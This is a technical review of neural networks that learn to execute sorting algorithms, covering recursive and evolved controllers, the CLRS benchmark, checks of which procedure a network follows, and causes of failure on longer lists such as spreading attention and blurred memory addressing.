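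V must also be small enough to check. The quicksort network receives four yes-or-no answers about the list and the pointers, so there are at most 16 combinations at a time. The single list [8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7] produced every case.

The bubble-sort network in the table was harder to check because it received the digits. Each pointer can show ten digits or an end marker, so two pointers have 121 combinations. For the proof, Cai and colleagues trained another version that received only a signal for whether the two items were in order. One list of ten items was then enough here too. This version also sorted every test list of up to 70 items. Its counterpart without recursion sorted 87% of lists with seven items, the longest length used in training, but only 7% of lists with eight.

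Both proved sorters therefore have a comparator supplied by hand. The proof covers how they use its output, and assumes that the comparator, the swap operation and the reference program are correct. The need for a proof also constrained the design. An earlier quicksort network generalised just as well in tests, but it could not move one pointer directly to another's position. The extra programs this required made it too hard to work out the cases needed for the proof.

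### From n³ to n log n

Li and colleagues achieved the same generalisation without recursion by removing the controller's internal state, and then tried to speed up sorting. The time to sort a list is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes. Both depend on the network's inputs and the operations it can use, so they changed these in stages.

| What the network receives | How it can change the list | Cost of a step | Steps needed | Total |
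|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of all pairs | Swap any two items | n² | n | n³ |
| 68 numbers about four pointers | Swap neighbours | constant | n² | n² |
| 129 numbers, including the last action | Swap items at any two pointers, call functions | constant | n log n | n log n |

The last row gives the fastest sorting the design allows, though a network may learn a slower method. Quicksort needs function calls because it has to return to the right-hand part of the list after sorting the left. A controller without internal state cannot store where that part begins, so the environment saves the pointer positions when the network calls a function and restores them when the function returns. The network has to learn when to make a call and which positions to pass on. It also receives its own last action, because several stages of quicksort would otherwise give it identical input.

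Pure imitation reproduced quicksort exactly but could not improve on it. To find a faster algorithm, Li and colleagues added a small amount of imitation to reinforcement learning with a penalty on every step. In each state s that the network reached through its own choices, a quicksort program supplied the action a′ it would take, and training added −0.001 · log p(a′ | s) to the loss. The small weight keeps the network close to quicksort early on but lets it depart where a different action saves steps. This method requires a program that can supply a sensible action in any state, but no stored traces.

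The network trained on lists of 30 to 50 items. It later sorted all 100 lists of 100,000 items, which took three days. It averaged 4.23 million steps per list, 8% fewer than quicksort's 4.60 million. Its number of steps rose by a factor of 12.5 from 10,000 items to 100,000, which matches n log n growth.

The length of the training lists affected which algorithm a penalty on steps favoured. At 20 items, insertion sort takes about 209 steps and quicksort 242, so the penalty favours insertion sort, even though it is slow on long lists. At 30 items, quicksort takes fewer steps, 400 against 475. Rewarding every swap that improved the order helped the network learn to sort sooner, but also made it more likely to get stuck with a slow procedure.

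The perfect accuracy means only that the network sorted every test list within the time limit, which in most tests was n² steps. The environment counts how many neighbouring items are in order and ends the run when all of them are, so the network never has to recognise that the list is sorted. Swaps also cannot lose or duplicate an item, so a run that ends before the limit always ends with a correct list.

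Li and colleagues could not prove that their fastest sorter always works. If a network only imitates its teacher, one can compare the two on every possible input, as in the proof for the recursive networks. A network whose steps differ from its teacher's would need a different kind of proof.

### Evolving a controller around a supplied comparator

The previous two systems have built-in pointers. *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, 2021) leaves more of the memory management to training. Its neural Harvard computer has two external memories whose slots correspond one to one. One holds the list items, and the other holds control information about them, such as a mark for an item already used. The controller works only with the control information. Separate modules, built by hand or trained beforehand,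 handle the items, compare them and determine when to stop.

The part that learns the algorithm has only 300 to 650 weights, depending on the task. It uses hard addressing. A read head can return to a slot that it or another head has just read, move to the slot written before or after the current one, or follow a link between a slot and the one the network was reading when it wrote to that slot. After a read, the network can change the control information in the slot it has just read.

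These choices have no gradient, so Tanneberg and colleagues trained the network with an evolution strategy:

1. Make 20 copies of the weights and add different random noise to each.
2. Run every copy on a batch of 32 lists and score it.
3. Move the original weights towards the noise that produced good scores.

If θ stands for the weights, ε_k for the random direction of copy k and u_k for a score based on its rank, the update is

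θ_new = θ + (α / 20σ) Σ_k u_k ε_k,

where σ = 0.1 sets the size of the noise and α = 0.01 the size of the update.

Computing the score still requires knowing the algorithm's steps. At each step, a copy of the network earns credit for retrieving the right item and for choosing the right operation. It stops earning credit after its first mistake. It gets no feedback about where it stores items, how it finds them again or what it writes in the control memory.

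The network was trained to perform selection sort on lists of up to 11 items, then tested on lists of 101, 501 and 1,001 items. In 11 of 15 training runs, it learned to sort every test list, which takes over a million correct steps for each of the longest lists. Across all 15 runs, the networks sorted an average of 86.1%, 87.7% and 86.1% of the lists at the three lengths, respectively, so the networks from the other four runs sorted about half on average.

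Tanneberg and colleagues attribute the failures to the control memory. A network may slightly and unnecessarily change a slot each time it reads from it, and these changes do no harm on short lists but add up on long ones. This is plausible, but accuracy did not fall between 101 and 1,001 items, so if small changes are the cause, they must cause most of the errors before lists reach 101 items.

The network also needed to change a slot after reading it in order to sort, presumably because this is how it marks used items. When the researchers removed this ability and added a second write head to compensate, the typical network could not sort even the shortest lists. A Differentiable Neural Computer with the same supplied modules and evolutionary training failed just as early.

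Because the controller never handles the items, it can sort a new kind of item if given a new comparator. A controller trained on binary numbers sorted decimal numbers without further training and made no errors on lists of up to 11 items.

### Learning the comparison as well

Yan and colleagues' Neural Execution Engine is a Transformer that learns selection sort from examples of the algorithm's intermediate states. It receives 8-bit numbers without a comparator, so it also has to learn which is smaller.

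At each step, the network outputs the smallest remaining number and a pointer to its position. A small additional network then uses the pointer to update a mask, which hides that position from attention in all later steps. This mask serves the same purpose as the mark on a used leaf in the tree memory. The mask also handles repeated numbers, because it hides only one position and leaves other copies visible.

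The mask allowed the Neural Execution Engine to sort long lists. Without a mask, the plain Transformer's attention became more spread out as it wrote more numbers, and it often repeated the same number. After training on 20,000 lists of up to eight numbers, the plain Transformer's item accuracy was below 10% on lists of 100. The Neural Execution Engine sorted all 100 test lists correctly at each of the lengths 25, 50, 75 and 100. With 95% confidence, its true whole-list error rate at each length is below about 3%.

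This is stronger evidence about comparison than a test with ten digits, especially since the tests again included lists of close numbers. Still, the network probably practiced nearly every comparison during training. There are 32,640 pairs of different 8-bit numbers, and 20,000 training lists of up to eight numbers contain each pair at least six times on average if all lengths are equally common. Yan and colleagues held back some numbers from training in their addition experiments, but not in their sorting experiments.

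They also trained a version for merge sort, which sorts small parts of a list and then combines them. The network learned the merging step, in which it keeps one position visible in each of two sorted lists, outputs the smaller of the two numbers and moves to the next position only in the list that number came from. It made no errors at the same four lengths.

### What each system was given

The systems differ in which parts the researchers supplied. For Cai and colleagues, the table describes the two sorters they proved correct, and for Li and colleagues, it describes the sorter that was faster than quicksort.

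| System | Comparator | Pointers and memory access | Traces | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* | Learned, for ten digits | Supplied pointers and swap | Every step | Learned, using a supplied counter and end markers |
| Cai and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied pointers and swap, plus a stack for quicksort | Every step, in recursive form | Learned, using a supplied signal that the work is done |
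| Li and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied pointers, swap and call stack | A teacher's action in each state reached | Supplied |
| Tanneberg and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied links between slots, learned use of them | Right item and operation at each step | Supplied |
| Yan and colleagues | Learned, for 8-bit numbers | Learned pointer and mask | Intermediate states | Learned |

None of these networks discovered how to sort. In each case the researchers chose a textbook algorithm, and the network learned to carry it out. The proofs for the recursive sorters depend on this, because they show that the network does the same thing as an existing program. Li and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms heavily inspired their choice of inputs and operations.

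The networks still had to learn the control flow, meaning which operation to apply next and to which items, but how much they had to learn varied. The traces for the recursive sorters specified every decision, and with four yes-or-no inputs the network had little more to learn than a short table of rules. The traces for the neural Harvard computer left out where to store items and how to mark them as used, so the network had to learn this itself. The researchers attribute the failures in four of 15 runs to this part.

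The network of Li and colleagues comes closest to a discovery, since it takes 7% to 8% fewer steps than quicksort on long lists by methods its teacher did not show it. But it learned to split the list from the teacher, and reinforcement learning alone had produced only a slow sorter. So the objection seems right about whole algorithms, while the reply holds for the bookkeeping and some refinements.

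The case for these systems is stronger when nobody can write the comparator, for example when the items are pictures. Reed and de Freitas also used the core that ran bubble sort to turn rendered images of cars to a standard view, and it succeeded for 89.9% of starting positions with cars it had not been trained on. Cai and colleagues note that their proof is impractical for such inputs because the number of cases becomes huge or infinite. One could still prove the control flow correct and train the comparator separately, but the comparator would have to be extremely accurate. If it made one error in a million comparisons, a selection sort that takes a million comparisons for 1,000 items would get at least one comparison wrong on 63% of lists. Quicksort would do so on about 1% of lists, because it makes only about 11,000 comparisons for 1,000 items.

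## Checking which procedure the network follows

All correct sorting algorithms produce the same output for the same list, at least when no two keys are equal, so they differ only in their intermediate steps. The table shows how three textbook methods change the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 over four rounds. Insertion sort moves the next item into its place among the items to its left. The version of selection sort shown here swaps the smallest unsorted item with the first unsorted item.

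| Round | Insertion sort | Selection sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The last row is the same for all three, so researchers cannot tell from outputs alone which method a network used, or whether it used one that is in no textbook. To find out, they have to examine or alter the network's intermediate states.

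### A benchmark that records the steps

The CLRS benchmark of Veličković and colleagues, named after a standard algorithms textbook, covers 30 algorithms. For each one it provides inputs, outputs and a record of the intermediate steps, called hints. Four of the algorithms are sorts: insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort. Merge sort is left out because it needs extra memory that does not belong to any input item.

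The benchmark represents every problem as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. In a sorting task, each list item is a node that holds a value and its original position, and every node connects to every other. The network leaves the numbers in place and points each item to the one before it in sorted order. For 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the correct answer points 5 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to itself.

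The network repeats three operations:

1. An encoder turns each node's value, position and current hints into a vector.
2. A processor, usually a graph neural network, sends messages between the nodes and updates their vectors.
3. Decoders predict the next hints from the updated vectors. After the last step, another decoder reads off the answer.

The processor uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for more steps on a longer list. For insertion sort, the hints are the current pointers and the two positions the algorithm is working on. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives the left and right pointers of quicksort as another example of hints.

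The training loss has two parts:

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t).

The first part measures errors in the final answer. The second adds up errors in the predicted hints over all steps t. During training, Veličković and colleagues replaced the network's own hints with the correct ones half the time. During testing, the network had to continue from its own predictions, but the reference algorithm still set the number of steps.

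The hints for insertion sort are also shortened to one step per inserted item, so a list of 16 items takes 15 steps. A program looks for an item's place by moving back one position at a time, but the processor can examine all positions at once.

### Perfect scores from networks that never saw the steps

The networks train on lists of at most 16 items, and the standard test uses 32 lists of 64 items. The table gives item accuracy, the percentage of pointers that are correct. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) lists the scores of Triplet-GMPNN and RANR, the two networks in the middle rows.

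| Network | Hints in training | Insertion sort | Bubble sort | Heapsort | Quicksort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing baseline, 2022 | yes | 19.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Memory-network baseline, 2022 | yes | 71.4 | 73.6 | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Triplet-GMPNN, 2022 | yes | 87.2 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 85.7 |
| RANR, 2024 | yes | 93.0 | 95.8 | 93.1 | 94.7 |
| FloydNet, 2026 | no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
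| Mohsenvand's general network, 2026 | no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.98 |

The first row shows a sharp drop from lists of 16, where the same message-passing network got 94% to 97% of the pointers right. The memory network, which treats the connections as a memory and queries it from the nodes, had the lowest average over all 30 algorithms but was the best of the original baselines at sorting. Even with 87.2% of pointers right, only about one in 6,000 lists of 64 items would have every pointer right if errors were independent.

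The latest scores are close to the limit of what the test can measure. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 99.98% for quicksort, averaged over three runs of 2,048 pointers each, which amounts to one wrong pointer in total. But sorting 32 lists without an error is still consistent with a whole-list error rate of about 9%.

Both 2026 networks were trained only on answers, without hints. When trained with hints, FloydNet ran out of memory on three of the four sorting algorithms and scored slightly lower than without them on the fourth, insertion sort, at 99.5%. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) had reported 98.7% for sorting without hints, against a previous best of 95.2%.

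Without hints, the four sorting tasks are the same task, so a perfect score on "heapsort" means only that the network sorts, and differences between its four scores come mostly from chance. When Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on a fixed set of lists instead of an unlimited supply, it scored 89.7% on bubble sort and 99.8% on quicksort, but the bubble-sort score had a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs.

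The number of steps is also evidence against insertion sort. Mohsenvand reads the general network's answer after eight passes through its processing block, but insertion sort on 64 items makes 63 insertions, so the network cannot be making one insertion per pass.

The network could take a much shorter route, because the item before x in sorted order is the largest item below x. Every node receives messages from all the others, so in principle all nodes can find their preceding items simultaneously, in one step. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023) tests the related idea that these networks are better suited to algorithms that perform many operations at once, using bubble sort as the sequential method for comparison.

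### Sorted by step 4

A network trained with hints may learn to produce the output without learning to predict the hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS network on insertion sort with lists of 16 elements. Over 1,000 updates, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely changed. The network's predictions of one representative hint stayed poor at all 15 steps.

The researchers then applied the output decoder early. It normally reads the answer from the node vectors after the last step, but it can process the vectors from any step. It returned a fully sorted list for 5 of 64 inputs after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10.

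The reference insertion sort finished 5 of these 64 lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. This is expected, because insertion sort can finish before its last step only if the last item is already the largest, which is true of one random list in 16, or 4 in 64.

After four steps, insertion sort has put the first five items in order and has not touched the other eleven. For half of the lists, the network's vectors evidently contained more information than that. The processor must have added much of it between steps 2 and 4, because the same decoder succeeded on 5 lists after step 2 and on 32 after step 4. The decoder may still have done some of the sorting, since the vectors carry the values of all the items from the start and the decoder scores pairs of items to choose its pointers.

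Early decoding does not rule out insertion sort, because the network could have followed the algorithm in one part of its vectors while computing the answer in another. The poor hint predictions make this unlikely, at least for this network. However, the hint loss might have fallen if Veličković and colleagues had trained for more than 10,000 updates.

The experiment also does not identify the method the network used instead, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge. They call the behaviour shortcut learning, but a network can depart from insertion sort without taking a shortcut. For example, finding the largest item below each item works for lists of any length if the comparisons are exact. Evidence for a shortcut has to come from tests on other lists, such as those of 64 items, on which the original baselines scored low.

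A match with the reference steps would not show which procedure the network follows either. *Mind The Gap* (2025) proposes two signs that a network executes an algorithm faithfully: perfect accuracy on longer inputs, and intermediate states that contain the same information as the algorithm's. It adds that a network with nearly perfect accuracy may still be unfaithful. Yu and colleagues found that FloydNet's layers followed the reference steps on another task, which was to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They caution that this does not establish that the network runs the reference algorithm.

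### Limiting what passes from step to step

A network is less able to follow a method of its own if it can carry very little information from one step to the next. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* applies this idea through three restrictions. After every step, each node and connection must be in one of a fixed number of states. Hard attention lets a node receive a message from only one other node. The input numbers stay outside the states and can influence only which message a node selects, for example the one with the smallest number. If an algorithm has to change the numbers, the network chooses from ready-made operations such as adding one number to another.

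When trained on the algorithms' steps, this design got perfect test scores on six graph problems. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and the test graphs up to 1,600. As with the recursive sorters, the restrictions also make a proof possible, because a larger graph adds no new combinations of states to check. The network did much worse when trained on answers alone. According to Mohsenvand, it then labelled 79% of nodes correctly on 64-node graphs in breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node.

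None of the six problems is sorting. Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the idea to insertion sort and called the result Discrete Neural Insertion Sort.

### One insertion, step by step

Their network arranges the positions of the list in a chain, so that each connects only to its neighbours. Every position holds a number and one of six roles:

- **i** marks the left number in the current comparison.
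- **k** marks the right number, which is the one being inserted.
- **j** marks the position where the current insertion began.
- **next j** marks the position where the next insertion will begin.
- **j and k** is a combined role for the first step of an insertion, when both fall on the same position.
- **nothing** applies everywhere else.

The following trace starts with the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, in which the first three numbers are already in order. The network now has to insert the 3.

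| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 (i) | 3 (j and k) | 7 (next j) | 6 > 3, swap |
| 2 | 2 | 4 (i) | 3 (k) | 6 (j) | 7 (next j) | 4 > 3, swap |
| 3 | 2 (i) | 3 (k) | 4 | 6 (j) | 7 (next j) | 2 < 3, stop |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 (i) | 7 (j and k) | next insertion begins |

The network does not have to compare numbers itself. Each connection carries a supplied comparison bit, which is 1 if the number at its sending end is larger than the one at its receiving end. From this bit and the roles at both ends, a small learned network computes a gate g that determines whether the receiver takes the sender's number. With s_v for the number at position v, the new number is

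s_v(new) = Σ_u g_uv s_u + (1 − Σ_u g_uv) s_v,

where u runs over the neighbours of v. In step 1, the gates in both directions between positions 3 and 4 should be 1, so the 6 and the 3 change places. All other gates should be 0. During training the gates can take values in between, which lets gradient descent adjust them. Two gates of 0.9 would turn 6 and 3 into 3.3 and 5.7. In use, the network rounds every gate to 0 or 1, so the numbers stay intact.

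A separate update sets each position's next role. Neighbouring positions exchange messages, and four learned outputs then set the four bits that encode the role. The network discards everything in the position's vector except these bits before the next step.

Local messages aren't enough for every change of role. At step 3, position 5 has to become the start of the next insertion, but the comparison that ended the current insertion took place at positions 1 and 2. The network therefore has an additional virtual node, which uses soft attention to gather information from all the connections and sends a summary to every position.

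Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the network on lists of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, and gave it the correct roles and numbers at the start of each step. In testing, it continued from its own results. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items, with every role correct at every step. A random list of 16 takes about 73 steps on average and a list of 128 about 4,190, so runs on the longest lists were, on average, just under 60 times as long as those in training. Mylonas and Spyropoulos do not report how many lists they tested, so the possible error rate is unknown.

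### How much of insertion sort was built in

Three training signals produced this result: the role of every position after each step, the number at every position, and whether the current insertion should continue or end. The third signal applied to the virtual node. Without it, the network sorted none of the test lists, even at length 16.

This failure is striking because the virtual node had access to everything it needed, and the correct roles already depended on when an insertion ended. However, whole-list accuracy of 0% does not show how badly the network failed, since nearly every list would come out wrong even if the network only started each new insertion at the wrong moment.

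The researchers supplied most of the algorithm before training began. The chain restricts swaps to neighbours, the comparison bits give the result of each comparison, the roles stand for the program's variables, and the training signals specify every step. The network still had to learn when to swap and how the roles move. With six possible roles at each end and one comparison bit, a gate can receive at most 72 different inputs, so an experimenter could check the whole swapping rule in a trained network.

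Such a check would also reveal a weakness with ties. The gate from k to i has to open when the number at i is larger, so it opens when its comparison bit is 0. But the bit is 0 whenever the number at k is not larger, which includes ties. When the numbers are equal, the gate from k to i therefore opens while the gate from i to k stays closed, and position i takes a copy of k's number. This is harmless if only the numbers matter, but if each number carried a colour, k's colour would overwrite i's.

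The movement of the roles is harder to prove correct than in the graph networks, because Mylonas and Spyropoulos use soft attention. The virtual node has to pick out the two connections between i and k, out of 30 connections in a list of 16 items and 254 in a list of 128. If these two always had an attention score six points above all the others, they would together get 97% of the attention at 16 items, 76% at 128 and 28% at 1,024. The trained network's margin was evidently large enough for 128 items, but the design does not guarantee that it is large enough for every length.

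The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can execute insertion sort exactly on lists much longer than its training lists, but weak evidence that training can discover the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave open whether a network could find suitable roles and signals by itself.

### A network can match every hint and still fail

The CLRS sorting network fitted its hints badly. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) studied the case where the hints are fitted well, using breadth-first search instead of sorting. The hint at each step is the set of nodes the search has reached so far.

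Of 23 recurrent networks trained from different seeds on 6,000 small graphs, six failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected, although all six reproduced every hint on every training graph. They worked correctly for some steps and then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got there. In 99% of the training graphs, the search never had to go further than five connections from the start, so the hints put almost no constraint on what the networks did in later steps.

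The researchers found the cause by changing the networks while they ran. Resetting the hidden state every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six networks. Each node also received its number of connections as an input, and holding this input at a typical training value repaired all six.

The hidden state might still count steps and trigger the failure at a certain number, or the unusual input might push the state a little further off course at each step. To distinguish these explanations, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi took a network that normally failed at step 16, ran it for 32 steps with the typical input, and then switched to the true input. If the network counted steps, it should fail immediately, at step 33. If only the unusual input pushed the state off course, it should last another 16 steps, until step 48. It failed at step 40, about halfway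 between. By a rule fixed in advance, three of the six networks matched the second explanation, three fell in between, and none matched the first.

An experimenter could run the same kind of test on a sorting network that fails on long lists, changing either the spacing of the keys or the number of steps while keeping the other constant.

### Checks to apply to a sorting network

These checks work on a trained network and need no retraining.

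| Check | What to do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early decoding | Apply the output decoder after every step | The answer is available before the supposed algorithm could have produced it | Which method produced it |
| Ablation | Switch off a layer, an attention head or the memory | The network needs that part | What the part computes |
| Forced attention | Make the network attend to an item of the experimenter's choice | Attending to an item causes the network to output it | How the network chooses an item by itself |
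| Memory plots | Record the slots it reads and writes for many lists | Items go to places that depend on their keys, or come out in key order | Whether the output depends on this pattern |
| New keys in the same order | Replace the keys without changing their ranking | Whether only comparisons matter | How the network uses the comparisons |

Ablation supports a claim about one part of the network. For example, switching off the second attention layer separated the two kinds of sorting Transformer. Mylonas and Spyropoulos instead left out a training signal, which shows what the network needs to learn a procedure, not which parts it uses after training.

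Plots of memory access are easy to misread. The Neural Turing Machine's write locations closely followed each item's priority, which suggests that the network sorted by computing an address from the priority. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to move a stored item to another slot and see whether its place in the output changes accordingly.

Testing each part of a network separately takes a long time when there are many parts. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adapted a faster method, attribution patching, to graph neural networks. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much replacing a part's activity would change the output. In two case studies, the adapted method recovered the groups of neurons that carried out the learned computation.

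Changing the keys without changing their order is a test that takes little compute and works on any network that returns positions. For example, the lists 12, 90, 31, 200 and 1, 3, 2, 4 should produce the same positions. If they don't, the network depends on the size of the keys or the gaps between them. Mohsenvand ran this test on 41 networks that receive numbers only through built-in comparisons, and none of their 5.3 million answers changed. On a shortest-path task, the general network, which receives the numbers themselves, changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers.

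## Diagnosing failures on longer lists and between training runs

If a network sorts every list of 16 items but fails at 128, the gaps between keys may be too small, its attention may spread over too many items, its memory addresses may blur, or it may run out of memory. Testing the network on lists of the training length with closely spaced keys shows whether small gaps are a cause. Each cause responds to a different change, so an experimenter can often tell them apart by altering one part of the trained network and running the same lists again.

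### Attention that spreads over more items

Suppose the item that should come next has an attention score d points above all its rivals, which are tied with one another. Among n items, its share of the attention is

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−d)).

Every added rival takes a small share, so w falls as the list grows even though no score has changed.

| Items in the list | Weight of the right item if d = 5 | Lead needed to keep the weight at 0.91 |
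|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 0.83 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 0.54 | 7.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 9.2 |

Whether this causes an error depends on how the network uses the blend. If it copies symbols, a weight of 0.54 is still enough to identify the correct one, because each of the other 127 has a weight of only 0.004. If it reads real numbers, the blend gives the wrong value. When the correct key is 0.2 and the others average 0.6, the network reads 0.24 from a list of 16 and 0.38 from a list of 128. Later layers also receive mixtures unlike any in training.

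Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that ordinary attention must eventually spread out as the list grows. If the highest and lowest scores in a list of n items differ by at most δ, no item can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention. In a Transformer with a finite vocabulary, δ has a fixed limit because there are finitely many input vectors and every layer either averages vectors or applies a continuous function to them.

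The length at which this matters varies widely between attention heads. On a code sample of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, had values of δ from 2.3 to 14.8, with an average of 5.7. In a head with the average δ, no token in that sample can get more than about 7% of the attention. In the head with the highest δ, one token could still get half of the attention among 2.6 million tokens.

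The researchers also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items and report one of its features. Averaged over ten seeds, accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. They then tried to sharpen the trained network's attention by lowering its temperature, a number that divides all scores before they become weights. They lowered the temperature more when attention was more spread out. This raised accuracy only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384.

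Sharper attention helps mainly when the right item still has the highest score, and in large sets a wrong item often scored highest. Much of the loss therefore probably came from ranking errors, which become more likely as the largest values get closer together. This suggests testing a sorting network by multiplying its attention scores by a number above 1 and rerunning the long lists. If accuracy recovers, the attention had spread too far. If it falls, the network is ranking wrong items first, and close keys are the more likely cause.

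Results for sorting algorithms were mixed. Veličković and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with the same temperature adjustment on text versions of 30 textbook algorithms. The adjustment improved accuracy on nearly all of them, but heapsort and bubble sort were among the exceptions. The text versions of these two fill much of the model's context and may have exceeded the range for which the researchers tuned the adjustment.

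### Giving rivals a weight of exactly zero

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced the function that turns scores into weights. In the version they tested, called entmax, an item with score z gets the weight

max(0, z/2 − τ)²,

where the network sets the threshold τ so that all weights add up to 1. Any item with z/2 below τ gets no attention at all. If the right item leads by two points or more, it has a weight of exactly 1, whether it has 15 rivals or 15,000.

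A fixed threshold rule can also cut off too much, because the range of scores tends to widen as a list grows. The researchers therefore added an adaptive version, which multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ. The constant δ is set to 1 in these tests, and each head learns to compute β and γ from its input.

They trained two-layer Transformers to sort lists of 64 items. The table gives whole-list accuracy.

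| Attention | 64 items | 128 items | 256 items | 512 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, scores scaled with log n | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the 32 highest scores kept | 100% | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Entmax | 100% | 99.3% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Adaptive entmax | 100% | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |

Changing only the attention function raised accuracy from 0% to 100% at 128 items, which is good evidence that spreading attention stops sorting Transformers from handling longer lists. It is surprising that logarithmic scaling failed, because Awasthi and Gupta had reached 45.2% with a similar factor on lists five times as long as the longest in their training data. The two groups used different networks and data, so the factor may work only in some settings.

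The network sorted 79.7% of lists of 256 items correctly, which means it got about 99.9% of items right if errors were independent. At that rate it would have sorted about 64% of lists of 512, but it sorted none, so something else must go wrong at that length. Adaptive entmax still reached 95.3% accuracy at 1,024 times the training length on a task that only required looking up stored items, so Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that putting items in a global order is inherently harder to extend to longer inputs.

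### Addresses that blur and numbers that drift

Repeated soft shifts can make a Neural Turing Machine's head lose its place. In Graves and colleagues' example, a shift puts 0.8 of the weight on the intended slot and 0.1 on each side, so after two shifts the intended slot has 0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66. Sharpening reverses this. Squaring the weights after the first shift gives 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the intended slot 0.97. If the head sharpens after every shift, that slot's weight settles at about 0.96, however long the list is.

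Blur builds up with each step a head takes, so late outputs typically mix neighbouring slots while early ones are clean. Close keys cause errors anywhere in the list. To test for blur, an experimenter can replace each weighting with one that selects only the slot with the largest weight. If the outputs improve, blur is confirmed. They may not improve even when blur is present, because some networks learn to depend on blends.

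The numbers in a controller's state can drift for the same reason. An error of 0.01 per step is harmless over 20 steps but may add up to 5 over 500. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, removed such errors by rounding the network's values after every step. With five permitted values between 0 and 1, which lie 0.25 apart, rounding removes any error below 0.125 before it can grow. The procedure has three parts:

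1. Train the network without rounding, but add a penalty equal to the average distance between its values and the nearest permitted ones.
2. After training, round to two permitted values, and increase their number until the network is as accurate on validation data as it was without rounding.
3. Use the rounded network on longer inputs.

Robinson trained on sequences of 8 to 20 symbols and tested on sequences of 900. Rounding alone raised the accuracy of a Neural GPU, a network described below, from 97% to 100% on binary addition and from 97% to 99% on matching parentheses. A network with an external memory scored 58% on copying, with or without rounding, because it had learned to rely on finely graded values. Adding the penalty raised its accuracy to 100%.

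Robinson did not test sorting. The memory heads in these experiments also move at most one slot per step, which suits copying but would make it slow to reach the next item in sorted order. The closest evidence for sorting comes from the discrete-state network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos.

### Memory that runs out or wraps around

A memory with a fixed number of slots limits how long a list the network can sort, however precise its addressing is. If a Neural Turing Machine writes 150 items one after another into a circular memory of 128 slots, the last 22 overwrite the first 22. This overwriting causes a sudden failure when the list length is near the number of slots, and it affects the earliest items most. Enlarging the memory should increase the length at which sorting fails.

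A network can also store the list in its controller's state instead of its external memory. This works in training because the state can hold a short list. Robinson looked for this by counting the distinct rounded states at each input length. On the parentheses task, the number grew exponentially in the Neural GPU but stayed constant in the network with external memory. If the number of states in a sorting network keeps growing with list length, the network will eventually run out of them, even if all its current test scores are perfect.

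### A theory of which memories allow unlimited lengths

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027), a preprint, presents a theory from November 2026 that tries to explain when training on short inputs can determine what a network does on inputs of any length. The theory focuses on what a learner reads from its memory when it chooses its next action. The paper calls a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as a position or a count does. A coincidence records only whether two things are the same, so it has the same two possible values at every length.

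If a learner's actions depend on a coordinate, training does not determine its behaviour on longer inputs, because the coordinate takes values there that never occurred in training. However long the training inputs are, another learner could give the same answers on all of them and different answers on longer ones. If a learner reads only coincidences, the current symbol, and states and records from finite sets, it can encounter only finitely many situations, so there are only finitely many possible rules. Each wrong rule fails at some finite length, and a learner that is correct up to the largest of these lengths is correct on every input that fits in its memory.

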